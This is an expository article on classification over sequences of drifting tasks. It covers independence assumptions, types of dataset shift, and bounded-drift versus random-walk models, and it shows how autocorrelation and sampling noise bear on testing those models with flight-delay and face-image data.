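# Learning classifiers over a sequence of tasks whose distributions drift

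## Classification tasks and the two independence assumptions

Classification is the branch of machine learning that sorts inputs into categories by learning from examples whose categories are known. The standard setting has one problem, one set of examples and one rule to learn, but many practical problems arrive in a sequence. An airline may want to predict which flights will run late in March, and then in April. A program may have to tell men from women in photographs of people aged 30, and then of people aged 31. The problems in such a sequence are similar but not identical, and adjacent ones are usually the most similar. Research on drifting tasks asks how examples from one problem can help with another when the problems change gradually. It draws on several fields whose terminology overlaps, including multi-task learning, domain adaptation, continual learning and the study of concept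 drift.

### Classifiers, samples and error

A classifier is a rule that takes an input x and returns a label y. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, gives the example of recognising one person, Mary: the input is an image, represented as a list of pixel intensities, and the label is 1 if the face is Mary's and 0 if it is not. Behind the problem stands a probability distribution p over pairs of input and label, which fixes how often each combination turns up. A task is one classification problem of this kind, and its distribution defines it. The error probability of a classifier h is the chance that h returns the wrong label for a fresh pair from p:

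R(h) = P( h(x) ≠ y ), where (x, y) comes from p.

The error probability therefore depends on both the classifier and the task. For example, the same classifier can make few errors on photographs of adults but many on photographs of infants.

The distribution p is unknown, and the learner has only a sample of n pairs from it. The fraction of those pairs that a classifier gets wrong, called the sample error, estimates the classifier's error probability. The estimate becomes more accurate as n grows.

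A simple example shows the effect exactly. Suppose two classes are equally frequent and each input is a single number. Each class is normally distributed with variance 1, and the two class means lie one unit either side of a midpoint. The best classifier puts its threshold at the midpoint and is wrong 15.9% of the time, because the classes overlap. A learner who knows which class has the larger mean, but not where the midpoint is, can estimate the midpoint by averaging the two class means in the sample. With n examples, half from each class, this estimate has variance 1/n, and the resulting classifier has an average error probability of Φ(−1/√(1 + 1/n)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The average error is 20.7% with 2 examples, 17.0% with 10 and 16.0% with 100. Most of the improvement comes from the first few examples, so a task with very few examples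 can benefit most from information from outside the task.

General theory gives a similar result without assuming normal classes. Baxter quotes a standard theorem for problems with two labels. With probability at least 95%, every classifier h in the set under consideration satisfies

R(h) ≤ sample error of h + √( (32/n) · ( v·ln(2en/v) + ln 80 ) ).

Here e is the base of natural logarithms and v is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the classifiers in the set can give every possible combination of labels. It measures how flexible the set is. For thresholds with a known direction, v = 1. The square root is then about 0.22 with 10,000 examples and 0.025 with a million. With 10 examples it exceeds 1, and the theorem gives no information. Because the guarantee covers every distribution, it is very loose for an easy one. The theorem limits only the gap between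 sample error and true error, so, as Baxter points out, if the set contains no good classifier, the error stays high however large the sample.

### Independence within tasks and between tasks

Both calculations assume within-task independence, meaning that the n examples are independent draws from the same distribution p. For a sequence of tasks with distributions p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, one can also assume between-task independence, where the distributions are themselves independent draws from one fixed source. Researchers abbreviate both assumptions as "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed, which makes them easy to confuse.

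Baxter's model makes both assumptions, one at each of two stages. A fixed source, which Baxter calls an environment and writes as Q, first yields a number of tasks, and each task then yields its own sample. In character recognition, for example, one task is to tell "A" from all other characters, and another is to do the same for "B". The order of the tasks carries no information. Once a learner has seen enough tasks, what it has learned should also suit new ones, since they come from the same source.

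Within-task independence can hold when between-task independence fails. Suppose a coin is tossed ten times a day and wears a little every night, so that its chance of landing heads drifts up or down. Given the day's chance of heads, the ten tosses are independent of one another. The chances on successive days are not independent draws from a fixed distribution, because each is the previous day's chance plus a small change. Shuffling the tosses within a day therefore loses no information, while shuffling the days loses the information that the coin's chance of heads was nearly the same on consecutive days.

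Face images sorted by age have this structure. *Supervised Learning with Evolving Tasks and Performance Guarantees* (Álvarez, Mazuelas and Lozano, 2025) uses UTKFace, a public collection of 23,500 images of people aged 0 to 116, and divides it by age into 94 tasks averaging 250 images each. Each image is labeled male or female. If the images of 30-year-olds show unrelated people, one image gives no information about the next beyond what the distribution for that age already implies, so within-task independence is reasonable. Between-task independence is unreasonable because faces at 31 look much like faces at 30 and very little like faces at 3.

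Flight delays sorted by date behave in the same way between tasks, but independence within a task is harder to justify. Álvarez and colleagues divide 539,383 flight records, each labelled delayed or not delayed, into 1,797 tasks of 300 consecutive records. The US Department of Transportation (2026) uses longer periods, basing its delay statistics on data that airlines file each month. With either division, conditions in one period tend to carry over into the next. Individual flights also affect one another. According to the aviation site FlyMag, federal data for May 2026 show late-arriving aircraft as the largest category of delay at Southwest Airlines. A plane that lands late tends to leave late, so two flights by the same plane are not independent examples, and 300 linked flights hold less information than 300 unlinked ones. In their experiments, Álvarez and colleagues draw training and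 test examples at random from within each group of 300. This makes the draws close to independent, but only if those 300 flights are treated as the whole population. A forecaster who receives flights in order of departure cannot rely on this random sampling.

The same experiments include two artificial collections. Both use 70,000 images of handwritten digits in 60 tasks, and the classifier must decide whether the digit is greater than 5. In the first collection, each task has a rotation angle chosen at random from its own three-degree band. The bands run in order from 0 to 180 degrees, so neighbouring tasks never differ by more than six degrees. In the second, each task's angle is chosen at random from the full circle, and neighbouring tasks differ by 90 degrees on average. Sampling within each task is the same in both collections, but only the second satisfies between-task independence.

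Pentina and Lampert (2015), in *Lifelong Learning with Non-i.i.d. Tasks*, observe that earlier theory mostly assumed independence between tasks, and they study two ways this assumption can fail. Tasks may come from one fixed source but depend on each other, or the source itself may change over time. The ordered digits are an example of the second, because each angle is drawn independently but from a band that keeps moving. The worn coin is different again, because each day's change builds on all the earlier ones. These differences matter when modeling task order formally.

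### What can change from one task to the next

González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, set out the usual classification of changes in a task's distribution, based on which part changes and which stays fixed. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks* (2022) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that is applied to images with new lighting or a new camera resolution. Under label shift, the frequencies of the labels change but the inputs within each class look the same as before. A classifier that predicts cancelled flights would have faced a large change in label frequency when the American cancellation rate fell from 2.9% in March 2026 to 0.9% in April, according to Chipkin, in *US Flight Cancellation Rate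 in April Is Down Month Over Month*. This is label shift only if cancelled flights looked alike in the two months, which is doubtful because the weather changes. Under concept shift, the relation between input and label changes. For example, González and colleagues mention a new cut-off for what counts as positive, as would happen if "delayed" came to mean thirty minutes late instead of fifteen.

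These categories overlap more than their definitions suggest. In the threshold example, if one class becomes nine times as frequent as the other and the distribution of numbers within each class stays the same, the change is pure label shift. But it also changes the relation between input and label. An input at the midpoint, which was equally likely to belong to either class, now has a 90% probability of belonging to the common class, and the best threshold moves 1.1 units towards the rare class, slightly past that class's mean. González and colleagues also describe an overlap with covariate shift. If the two classes occupy separate intervals of the line, a change in their frequencies changes the distribution of inputs but not the label of any input, so it fits the definitions of both label shift and covariate shift. They reserve "covariate shift" for cases in which the distribution of inputs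 within a class changes too.

Concept shift is also hard to measure because it compares the labels that two tasks give to the same input, and some inputs may occur in only one task. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the usual measure is then ill-defined, because if a task never produces an input, any label probabilities for that input are consistent with the task's distribution. They instead match the inputs of one task to nearby inputs of the other, keeping the total distance between matched inputs small while spreading the matches somewhat, and then compare labels across the matched pairs. This gives a single well-defined number even when the tasks share no inputs, though the number depends on the choice of distance between inputs.

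Which kind of change dominates depends on the data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes changes in the inputs as prevalent in computer vision, where people label images consistently. It describes changes in the relation between input and label as prevalent in tabular data, where important variables are often missing. Face images fit this description because faces age but the meaning of the label does not change. Flight records also fit it because schedules leave out the weather, so the same scheduled departure can have quite different chances of delay in January and June.

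### Four settings for learning from a sequence

Methods also differ in which tasks supply examples and which tasks need a classifier. Álvarez and colleagues group the main possibilities into four settings, by whether the sequence is complete or still growing and whether the goal is a classifier for one task or for all of them.

| Setting | Tasks that supply samples | Tasks that need a classifier | Example |
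|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-source domain adaptation | 1 to k−1, all at hand | task k only | Eleven months of flights, used to predict delays in the twelfth |
| Classification under concept drift | 1 to k−1 at step k, with more to come | task k, then k+1, and so on | A delay forecast renewed every month |
| Multi-task learning | 1 to k, all at hand | all k tasks | One classifier for each age in a finished collection of faces |
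| Continual learning | 1 to k at step k, with more to come | all k tasks so far, at every step | A portrait archive that gains a decade at a time and must stay searchable throughout |

"Concept drift" in the second row covers any change in the task, including a change in the inputs alone, so it is broader than concept shift as defined above. "Domain adaptation" often has a narrower meaning than it does here. *Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) uses it only for a target task whose examples are unlabelled, whereas the method of Álvarez and colleagues can also use a labelled sample from the target when there is one.

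When only the latest task counts, an old task is worth remembering only as far as it helps with the new one. Continual learning also requires good performance on the old tasks, so the learner has to retain knowledge from even the earliest, as *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks* stresses. In this setting, a later sample can improve an earlier classifier. For example, photographs of 31-year-olds help a classifier for 30-year-olds as much as photographs of 29-year-olds do. This doesn't help a flight delay forecaster, because nobody needs a forecast for March once April's records exist. The gap between the last labelled task and the next one can also be longer than a single step. The federal report of July 2026 covers flights in May, so a forecaster who relied on it to predict August would have no examples from June or July.

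The order in which tasks resemble each other can differ from the order in which their samples arrive. For flights the two coincide, since both follow the calendar. The face tasks are ordered by age, but all 94 samples are available at once, and a collector could add the ages in any order, such as the 40-year-olds after the 60-year-olds. Neighbouring ages would still be just as similar, but a learner that used the order of arrival as the task order would treat the wrong tasks as neighbours.

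## Three assumptions about how task distributions follow one another

A learner that borrows examples from neighbouring tasks needs an assumption about how quickly tasks become less similar along the sequence. Three assumptions are common in the theory. The first is that tasks are interchangeable, meaning they are drawn independently from one fixed source. The second is bounded drift, where each task differs from its neighbours by at most a fixed amount. The third is that tasks evolve, changing at random with no preferred direction. The amount by which two tasks t places apart differ depends on the assumption, which therefore affects how far away a useful example can be.

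Comparing them requires a numerical summary of a task. Álvarez and colleagues use what can be called the feature average. They choose a vector of measurements Φ(x, y) of an input and its label, and take its expected value under the task's distribution:

τⱼ = E[ Φ(x, y) ], where (x, y) comes from pⱼ.

In the threshold example, where the two classes are equally frequent, the input itself can serve as the measurement, and its average is the midpoint. For flights, one component could be 1 for a delayed flight and 0 for any other, so that its average is the share of flights delayed. For a single component, the quantity of interest is the mean squared difference at distance t:

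D(t) = E[ (τⱼ₊ₜ − τⱼ)² ].

D(t) compares the true averages, so it contains no sampling error.

### Interchangeable tasks

Tasks are interchangeable when they are drawn independently from a fixed distribution Q over all possible tasks, as in Baxter's two-stage model. In a face-recognition environment, for example, Q puts most of its probability on face-recognition problems.

Let V be the variance of the feature average across tasks from Q. Two different tasks have independent feature averages with the same mean, so their variances add:

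D(t) = V + V = 2V for every t ≥ 1.

The difference is flat. The task next door is no better a guide than one a hundred places away.

In return, the assumption supports guarantees about unseen tasks. Suppose we pick the best classifier in a set for each task, and the errors of these classifiers average 5% over Q. Baxter applies Markov's inequality, which here implies that for at most a quarter of new tasks, the best classifier has an error of 20% or more. This holds only if the new tasks also come from Q. If the learner has seen faces aged 20 to 40 and the next task is age 80, the average error over the earlier ages does not limit the error at age 80.

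### Bounded drift

Bartlett (1992), in *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*, studied a distribution that changes slowly but continually while learning goes on. Bartlett measured the change by the largest change in the probability of any subset of the domain. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, give the modern form for labelled examples:

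TV(pⱼ, pⱼ₊₁) = max over events A of | pⱼ(A) − pⱼ₊₁(A) | ≤ Δ.

TV stands for total variation distance, and an event is any set of input–label pairs, such as "departs after six and is delayed". With Δ = 0.01, no event's probability can change by more than one percentage point between neighbouring tasks. The same limit is assumed in a line of work from the early 1990s to *The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment* (Long, 1999). Much of this theory takes only one example from each distribution, so Δ limits the change per example, whereas for tasks with n examples each it limits the change per task.

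The triangle inequality extends the limit to distant tasks. If each of t steps changes an event's probability by at most Δ, all of them together change it by at most tΔ. The average of a feature that lies between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than the total variation distance, so

(τⱼ₊ₜ − τⱼ)² ≤ t²Δ².

The squared difference reaches this upper bound when every step is as large as allowed and in the same direction. For example, if the share of delayed flights rises by one percentage point per task, it is ten points higher after ten tasks, and the squared difference is a hundred times that of a single step. But the bound can be far larger than the actual squared difference. A sequence that alternates between two distributions satisfies bounded drift, yet tasks an even number of steps apart have identical distributions. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) note in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with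 Unknown Distribution Drift* that the sum of the step sizes can be much larger than the largest actual difference between the current task and the earlier ones in use.

Mazzetto and Upfal also measure the steps differently, by discrepancy. For classification, this is the largest change in error probability, from one task to the other, of any classifier in the set under consideration. Changes that affect no classifier's error therefore don't add to the discrepancy. In the threshold example, moving the midpoint by a small amount δ changes the probability of some event by about 0.40δ, but changes any threshold's error by at most about 0.18δ.

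### Evolving tasks

Álvarez and colleagues assume that each distribution equals the previous one plus a random change:

pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + εⱼ₊₁, where the changes ε are independent and have mean zero.

They contrast this with Bartlett's assumption and with the changing environments of Pentina and Lampert, in which the requirement is that the change at each step be slight. Under the evolving assumption, the feature average is a random walk, τⱼ₊₁ = τⱼ + wⱼ₊₁, with independent steps w of mean zero. The mean square of a step is the expected squared change, d. Over t places, the difference between two tasks is the sum of t steps:

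τⱼ₊ₜ − τⱼ = wⱼ₊₁ + wⱼ₊₂ + … + wⱼ₊ₜ.

Squaring the sum gives t squared terms, each with mean d, and a set of products of two different steps. Each product has mean zero, because the steps are independent and have mean zero. Therefore, if d is the same at every step,

D(t) = t·d.

The evolving assumption restricts the direction of the steps, while bounded drift restricts their size. Suppose the midpoint in the threshold example moves with d = 0.001, so a typical step is 0.032. If each step is 0.032 up or down with equal probability, the sequence satisfies both assumptions, with Δ = 0.013. If the steps are normally distributed, a very large one is possible, so no Δ below 1 covers them all. A midpoint that moves up by 0.032 every time satisfies only bounded drift. The evolving assumption is also more detailed, since d can differ for each component of the feature average and for each step, whereas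 Δ is a single number for the whole sequence.

The table compares the three growth laws in the threshold example, with the mean squared difference between neighbouring tasks the same in all three. Each cell gives D(t) and, in brackets, the error probability when the ideal classifier for one task is applied to the task t places later. The first two columns assume the differences are normally distributed. The best possible error is 15.9%.

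| Distance t | Interchangeable tasks | Evolving tasks | Bounded drift, every step the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 (15.9%) | 0.001 (15.9%) | 0.001 (15.9%) |
| 10 | 0.001 (15.9%) | 0.01 (16.0%) | 0.1 (17.1%) |
| 100 | 0.001 (15.9%) | 0.1 (17.0%) | 10 (49.2%) |

An estimate of the midpoint from ten balanced examples has a sampling variance of 0.1. For evolving tasks, perfect knowledge of a task 100 places away is therefore about as useful as ten examples from the current one. With a steady trend, perfect knowledge becomes no more useful than those ten examples after only ten places, and after 100 the old classifier is little better than chance.

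*To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) applies the same three laws to the weights of the best model for each task. The expected squared distance of the k-th task's best weights from a fixed origin stays bounded, grows like k in a random walk, or grows like k² when the weights move at constant velocity. The bounded class includes more than interchangeable tasks. For example, the best weights can move slowly around a circle, so that neighbouring tasks have very similar weights. Weights and distributions can also change at different speeds. Ma and colleagues point out that the best linear classifier's weights can change a great deal even when the total variation distance between distributions is small. This can happen when a wide gap separates the classes, because many boundaries then fit almost equally well and a few new examples in the gap can change which one is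 best.

### Trends, jumps, seasons and shuffled tasks

Real sequences often mix a trend with random movement. If each step is a constant μ plus an independent random part with mean zero and variance v, then

D(t) = t·v + t²·μ².

If v = 0.001 and μ = 0.005, the trend is less than a sixth of a typical random step and would be hard to notice between neighbouring tasks. At distance 10 it contributes a fifth of the squared difference, and beyond distance 40 it contributes more than half. A random walk therefore describes nearby tasks fairly well but distant tasks poorly. Faces sorted by age probably have such trends, since wrinkles accumulate. The ordered digits of Álvarez and colleagues have a trend by construction, because the rotation angle advances by three degrees per task on average. If angles are drawn uniformly within each band, the mean squared difference in angle at distance t is 9t²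 + 1.5 square degrees, which is almost proportional to t². Bounded drift covers such a sequence but doesn't use its predictable direction, which a learner can use to extrapolate if it estimates the velocity.

Neither drift assumption handles sudden jumps well. Suppose the midpoint usually stays still, but at each task it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of jumping one unit up or down. Then d = 0.001, as before, and D(t) = t·d is exactly right. But about 90% of sequences contain no jump in 100 steps, and in those the old classifier remains perfect. After a single jump, its error is 26%. A learner should use all the earlier tasks until a jump happens, then discard those from before the jump, but this can't be inferred from a single value of d. Bounded drift does worse. Δ has to cover the jump, which has a total variation distance of 0.38, so after three steps the ceiling tΔ exceeds 1 and no longer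 rules out any distribution.

Another assumption limits the total change over the whole sequence. In *Learning under Distributional Drift*, Zaichyk (2025) describes this limit as a variation budget, a cap on the sum of the distances between consecutive distributions. One jump of 0.38 uses 0.38 of the budget, however many tasks without drift surround it. Thirty-eight steps of 0.01 use the same amount. As Zaichyk notes, the budget does not record how the drift is spread over time.

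Some changes that look like jumps take several tasks to complete. *CaDrift* (2026) describes gradual drift as a period in which examples from the old and new distributions arrive together before the new one takes over. An airline would produce this pattern if it replaced its fleet over ten months, with the new planes' share of flights rising by a tenth each month. If each type of plane keeps its own distribution, every feature average moves in a straight line from its old value to its new one. The squared difference between averages grows like t² during the replacement, and the tasks stop changing once it is complete.

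Seasonal tasks break the link between distance and difference altogether. *Continuous Evolution Pool* (2025) defines recurring drift by three successive times, with the same distribution at the first and last and a different one in between. Suppose the share of delayed flights follows a smooth yearly cycle of amplitude A. Averaged over starting months, the squared difference is

D(t) = A²·(1 − cos(2πt/12)).

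Suppose a parameter of the task distribution follows a yearly sine wave of amplitude A. The mean squared difference in that parameter is 0.13A² for tasks one month apart, 2A² for tasks six months apart and zero for tasks twelve months apart. A random walk with the same mean squared monthly change would give 1.6A² at twelve months. The bounded-drift assumption does hold, with monthly steps of at most 0.52A, but it allows a difference of up to 6.2A between consecutive Januaries, which are identical.

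The task most similar to next January's is therefore last January's, and any method that favours recent tasks will give it too little weight. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) examines recency weights for measuring a classifier's performance on a stream. One of its schemes multiplies every earlier weight by a constant α at each step. If a forecaster weighted monthly tasks this way with α = 0.9, then in December the preceding January would get 3.1% of the weight, while July, in the opposite season, would get 5.9%. One remedy is to split the tasks into twelve sequences, one for each calendar month, so that consecutive tasks are a year apart. The evolving assumption may then be reasonable within each sequence, but each has only a twelfth as many tasks. *Continuous Evolution Pool* instead keeps separate forecasting models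 for different recurring distributions and retrieves one when its distribution returns.

Shuffling has the opposite effect to sorting by month, because it destroys a useful order. Two different positions in a sequence of k tasks are (k + 1)/3 places apart on average. After k evolving tasks are shuffled, the expected squared difference between any two of them is therefore (k + 1)·d/3 at every distance, so the curve is flat, as it is for interchangeable tasks. With 100 tasks and d = 0.001, this is 0.034, or 34 times the original value for neighbours. In the ordered digits, shuffling would raise the root-mean-square difference in angle between neighbours from 3.2 to 74 degrees.

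Shuffling the tasks also makes the steps between them dependent. For interchangeable tasks, consecutive steps have a correlation of −½, because a fall usually follows an unusually high value. Statistical tests can detect such patterns. But a flat curve might mean only that the tasks are in the wrong order, as when face samples are sorted by arrival instead of age.

### The limits of a random walk between 0 and 1

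A basic objection to the evolving assumption is that probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so they cannot indefinitely follow a random walk whose steps have a fixed variance d. For example, suppose a feature takes values between 0 and 1, such as the indicator of a delayed flight, and its average has a known starting value. After t steps, the variance of the average is t·d. A quantity between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 1/4, so t·d ≤ 1/4. With d = 0.001, the walk can last at most 250 steps.

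The limit is that high only if the starting value τ₁ is 0.5. Because the steps have mean zero, the expected value stays at τ₁, and a quantity between 0 and 1 with mean τ₁ has variance at most τ₁(1 − τ₁). If 10% of flights are delayed at the start, the limit falls to 90 steps.

Assuming full independence limits the number of steps even more. Independent steps can all take their highest values in the same sequence, or all their lowest, so their ranges add. A step with variance d has a range of at least 2√d. The total range must fit between 0 and 1, so t ≤ 1/(2√d), which allows only 15 steps when d = 0.001.

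The limit of 250 applies to steps that are merely uncorrelated, and an artificial example reaches it. The value starts at 0.5 and changes only once, at one of 250 steps chosen at random, when it jumps to 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each step has mean zero and mean square 0.25/250 = 0.001. The product of two different steps is always zero, so the steps are uncorrelated, but they are dependent because a jump at one step rules out a jump at any other.

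In the flight collection, which has 1,797 tasks, a constant d over the whole sequence could be no larger than 0.00014 for a feature between 0 and 1, even with uncorrelated steps. These limits don't apply to the midpoint in the threshold example, which can be any number. They don't apply to bounded drift either, because the total length of a path can keep growing while the path stays inside a bounded region, as Zaichyk observes of a related measure.

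The natural reply is that the random walk is a local approximation. Suppose a feature average is pulled gently back towards a long-run mean, so that its expected distance from the mean shrinks by a factor φ at each step. If V is its long-run variance, then

D(t) = 2V·(1 − φᵗ).

With φ = 0, the expected squared difference between two tasks is the same at every distance, as it is for interchangeable tasks. With φ just below 1, it grows at first almost as it does in the random walk, then levels off. For V = 0.05 and φ = 0.99, the expected squared difference between consecutive tasks is 0.001. At distance 10 it is 0.0096, against 0.010 for the random walk. At distance 100 it is 0.063, against 0.1, and it never exceeds 0.1 at any distance.

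The random walk needs to be a good approximation only over a short stretch of tasks if distant tasks receive little weight. For a feature between 0 and 1 with the largest possible variance, 0.25, and ten examples per task, s = 0.025. With d = 0.001 and a long history, the best linear estimate of the current average then puts 95% of its weight on the latest 15 tasks. Álvarez and colleagues also estimate d from nearby tasks, so their method does not depend on one value for the whole sequence.

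Álvarez and colleagues state all their theorems for independent changes, but their two theorems on best linear estimates hold under a weaker assumption. The mean squared error of a linear estimate depends only on variances and correlations, so the proofs still work if the changes have mean zero and are uncorrelated with each other and with the sampling errors. The sampling error in a proportion is not fully independent of the task anyway, because its variance, τ(1 − τ)/n, depends on the proportion itself.

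Their high-probability error bounds, which limit how often the estimate is badly wrong, need stronger assumptions because variances alone give only weak limits on rare large errors. The theorems require each change to be sub-Gaussian, meaning that large values are no more likely than under a suitably scaled normal distribution, and they use independence to show that the sum of many changes is sub-Gaussian too. Independence is probably stronger than necessary. A similar bound holds if each change has mean zero and suitably light tails whatever the earlier changes were, and a feature average near 0 or 1 can meet this condition by taking smaller steps. But the bounds as stated assume independence, which can last at most 15 steps for a feature between 0 and 1 with d = 0.001.

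## Measuring the correlation between successive tasks

Interchangeable tasks, steady trends and random walks leave different patterns in a sequence of samples, so the data can help a learner choose between them. A learner that chooses a random walk also needs a value for d, the expected squared change from one task to the next. Both the choice and the value of d are difficult to get right because the learner has only sample averages, and sampling noise can hide a real correlation or create a misleading one.

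### From tasks to time series

To build the vector of measurements Φ(x, y), Álvarez and colleagues describe the input by q numbers and make one copy of those numbers for each possible label. They keep the values in the copy for the actual label and set every other copy to zeros, so with two labels the vector has 2q components. For the handwritten digits, the q numbers are the 784 pixel values, which gives 1,568 components. For the other image collections, they come from the last layer of ResNet18, a neural network already trained on images. For tables such as the flight records, they are random Fourier features, which are waves computed from random combinations of the columns.

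A small example for flights uses two numbers per flight, a constant 1 and an indicator that is 1 for an evening departure. Suppose that 180 of the 300 flights in a task are punctual, 60 of them in the evening, and 120 are delayed, 72 of them in the evening. The sample averages are then 0.60 and 0.20 for the punctual copy, and 0.40 and 0.24 for the delayed copy. The next 300 flights give four new averages. Over 1,797 tasks, each average becomes a series of 1,797 values, which time-series methods can analyse. Position in the sequence serves as time, so for the face photographs "time" is the person's age.

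The choice of measurements determines which changes are visible. In the threshold example, suppose the midpoint stays at 0 while the distance from it to each class mean shrinks from 1 unit to half a unit. The best possible error rises from 15.9% to 30.9%, but the average input stays at 0. Using a separate copy of the input for each label, set to 0 for examples with the other label, would reveal the change, because the averages of the two copies would move from −0.5 and 0.5 to −0.25 and 0.25.

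For one component, write τ̂ⱼ for the average in task j's sample and τⱼ for the true average. Then

τ̂ⱼ = τⱼ + vⱼ,

where the sampling error vⱼ has mean zero and variance s. With 300 independent flights and a true delayed share of 0.40, s is 0.0008, so a typical sampling error is 2.8 percentage points.

### Autocorrelation and partial autocorrelation

Autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with itself at some distance, which statisticians call the lag. If the mean and variance of the series stay constant, the autocorrelation at lag t is

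ρₜ = Cov(τⱼ, τⱼ₊ₜ) / Var(τⱼ).

A high autocorrelation at lag 2 may be only a by-product of the correlation at lag 1. If March resembles February and February resembles January, then March will resemble January to some extent, even if January has no direct influence on March. Partial autocorrelation removes this indirect resemblance. At lag t, it is the correlation between τⱼ and τⱼ₊ₜ after subtracting from each its best linear prediction based on the values in between.

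At lag 1 there is nothing in between, so the partial autocorrelation is simply ρ₁. At lag 2 there is one value in between. If the series has mean zero and variance 1, the best linear prediction of either outer value is ρ₁ times the middle one. The two remainders have covariance ρ₂ − ρ₁², and each has variance 1 − ρ₁². Their correlation is therefore

(ρ₂ − ρ₁²) / (1 − ρ₁²).

For example, if ρ₁ = 0.8 and ρ₂ = 0.64, the partial autocorrelation at lag 2 is zero, because two steps at lag 1 would already produce a correlation of 0.8² = 0.64. If ρ₂ is 0.7 instead, the partial autocorrelation is 0.17.

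Interchangeable tasks have independent feature averages, so their autocorrelations and partial autocorrelations are zero at every lag. The variance of a random walk grows with each step, so the correlation between two of its values depends on their position in the sequence as well as on the lag. If the walk has a known starting value, the correlation between its values after j steps and after j + t steps is √(j/(j + t)). After 100 steps, the correlation with the next task is 0.995, and the correlation with the task ten steps later is 0.95. The partial correlation is high at lag 1 and zero at longer lags, because earlier values don't help predict the next value once the latest one is known.

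### Flight delays and faces

Álvarez and colleagues use this difference to test the evolving assumption on the flight records and the UTKFace photographs. They compute the partial autocorrelations of each component and plot the average and standard deviation over components at each lag. The average is clearly above zero at lag 1 in both collections, and it is also above zero at lag 2 for the flights. They conclude that the evolving assumption describes these collections better than the assumption of interchangeable tasks, and that some collections may need a model in which a task depends on more than the one just before it.

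The fewer the tasks, the larger a value must be to be clearly above zero. For k interchangeable tasks, a sample partial autocorrelation falls within about 1.96/√k of zero 95% of the time. This limit is 0.05 for the 1,797 flight tasks and 0.20 for the 94 ages. Yearbook, a collection of American school portraits in the same experiments, has only ten tasks, one per decade, so the limit would be 0.62 and the test has little power. The standard deviations in the plot measure how much the components differ from one another. A narrow spread does not make the average reliable, because the hundreds of components are computed from the same flights and are not independent.

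The flight records also show that components change at different speeds. Álvarez and colleagues plot three components over time. One for the first label changes more slowly than another for the same label, and one for the second label often rises when the others fall. They argue that a single rate of change for the whole task, such as one learning rate or window size, is therefore inadequate, and they estimate d separately for each component.

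Components may move in opposite directions, though, simply because the label frequencies change. Each component is the frequency of its label multiplied by the average of the measurement within that class. If delayed flights become more common, every component for delayed flights with a positive average rises and every such component for punctual flights falls, even if neither class of flight has changed. In the small example above, increasing the delayed share from 0.40 to 0.50, with the same proportion of evening departures in each class, would change the four averages from 0.60, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.24 to 0.50, 0.17, 0.50 and 0.30. The difference in speed is better evidence for a separate d, although some of the movement in any component is sampling noise.

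The high value at lag 1 is good evidence against interchangeable tasks, but it does not show that the series is a random walk. A mean-reverting series, whose expected deviation from its long-run mean is multiplied by φ at each step, has a partial autocorrelation of φ at lag 1 and zero at every later lag. With φ = 0.99, the plot looks almost the same as for a random walk. The two are hard to tell apart in a short sequence. Even for a true random walk of 100 tasks, regressing each value on the previous one gives a coefficient below about 0.86 one time in twenty.

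A steady trend produces a similar plot. If a feature's average rises by the same amount at each of 94 tasks, its sample partial autocorrelations are 0.97 at lag 1 and −0.02 at lag 2. The trend passes the test even though it violates the evolving assumption, since its changes do not have mean zero. This matters for faces sorted by age, where trends are likely.

### How sampling noise creates correlation at lag 2

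The lag-2 value for the flights could mean that the true averages have some momentum, so that a rise tends to follow a rise. But a random walk without momentum can also produce it when there is sampling noise. The latest sample average is then an imprecise estimate of the latest true average, so the sample average before it adds information about the level of the series and helps to predict the next value.

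The threshold example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the midpoint starts from a known value and has taken 100 steps with d = 0.001, so its variance is 0.1, equal to the sampling variance s. Across repetitions of the whole sequence, the sample averages of tasks 100 and 101 have a correlation of 0.50. The partial correlation between the sample averages of tasks 100 and 102, controlling for that of task 101, is 0.33, whereas for the true midpoints it is zero.

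Noise has the same effect on a series with constant variance. Let λ be the fraction of the variance of the sample averages that comes from true differences between tasks. Sampling errors in different tasks are independent, so noise increases the variance but leaves the covariances alone, and every autocorrelation shrinks from ρₜ to λρₜ. If the true series has ρ₂ = ρ₁², and therefore no partial autocorrelation at lag 2, the observed series has

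λ(1 − λ)ρ₁² / (1 − λ²ρ₁²).

This is positive whenever λ lies strictly between 0 and 1 and ρ₁ is not zero. Suppose the true share of delayed flights has a mean of 0.40, a standard deviation of ten percentage points, and a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring tasks. Samples of 300 flights then give λ = 0.93 and a partial autocorrelation of 0.10 at lag 2. That is about twice the limit for 1,797 interchangeable tasks, even though noise is only 7% of the variance. The positive value that Álvarez and colleagues found for the flights is therefore weak evidence for momentum.

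One remedy is to estimate s from the examples within each task and subtract it from the variance of the sample averages before computing the autocorrelations. In the flight example, this restores the true values of 0.8 and 0.64, and the partial autocorrelation at lag 2 becomes zero. The correction works poorly when ρ₁ is close to 1, because the denominator 1 − ρ₁² is then so small that a slight error in s has a large effect.

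Noise can also hide drift at lag 1. In 100 tasks of the threshold example, the midpoint wanders so little compared with the sampling error that the sample autocorrelation at lag 1 is typically around 0.1. Interchangeable tasks would often produce a value that high by chance, so a real random walk can look like interchangeable tasks in a short sequence. In 1,000 tasks, the typical values are about 0.5 at lag 1 and 0.35 at lag 2, so the random walk can look like a series with longer memory.

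### Squared difference against distance

A more direct check is to measure how the squared difference between tasks grows with the distance between them, and compare this with the growth implied by each of the three assumptions. For each distance t, one averages the squared difference between the two tasks' sample averages over all pairs of tasks t places apart, then plots the result against t. In geostatistics, half of this average, plotted against distance, is called a variogram.

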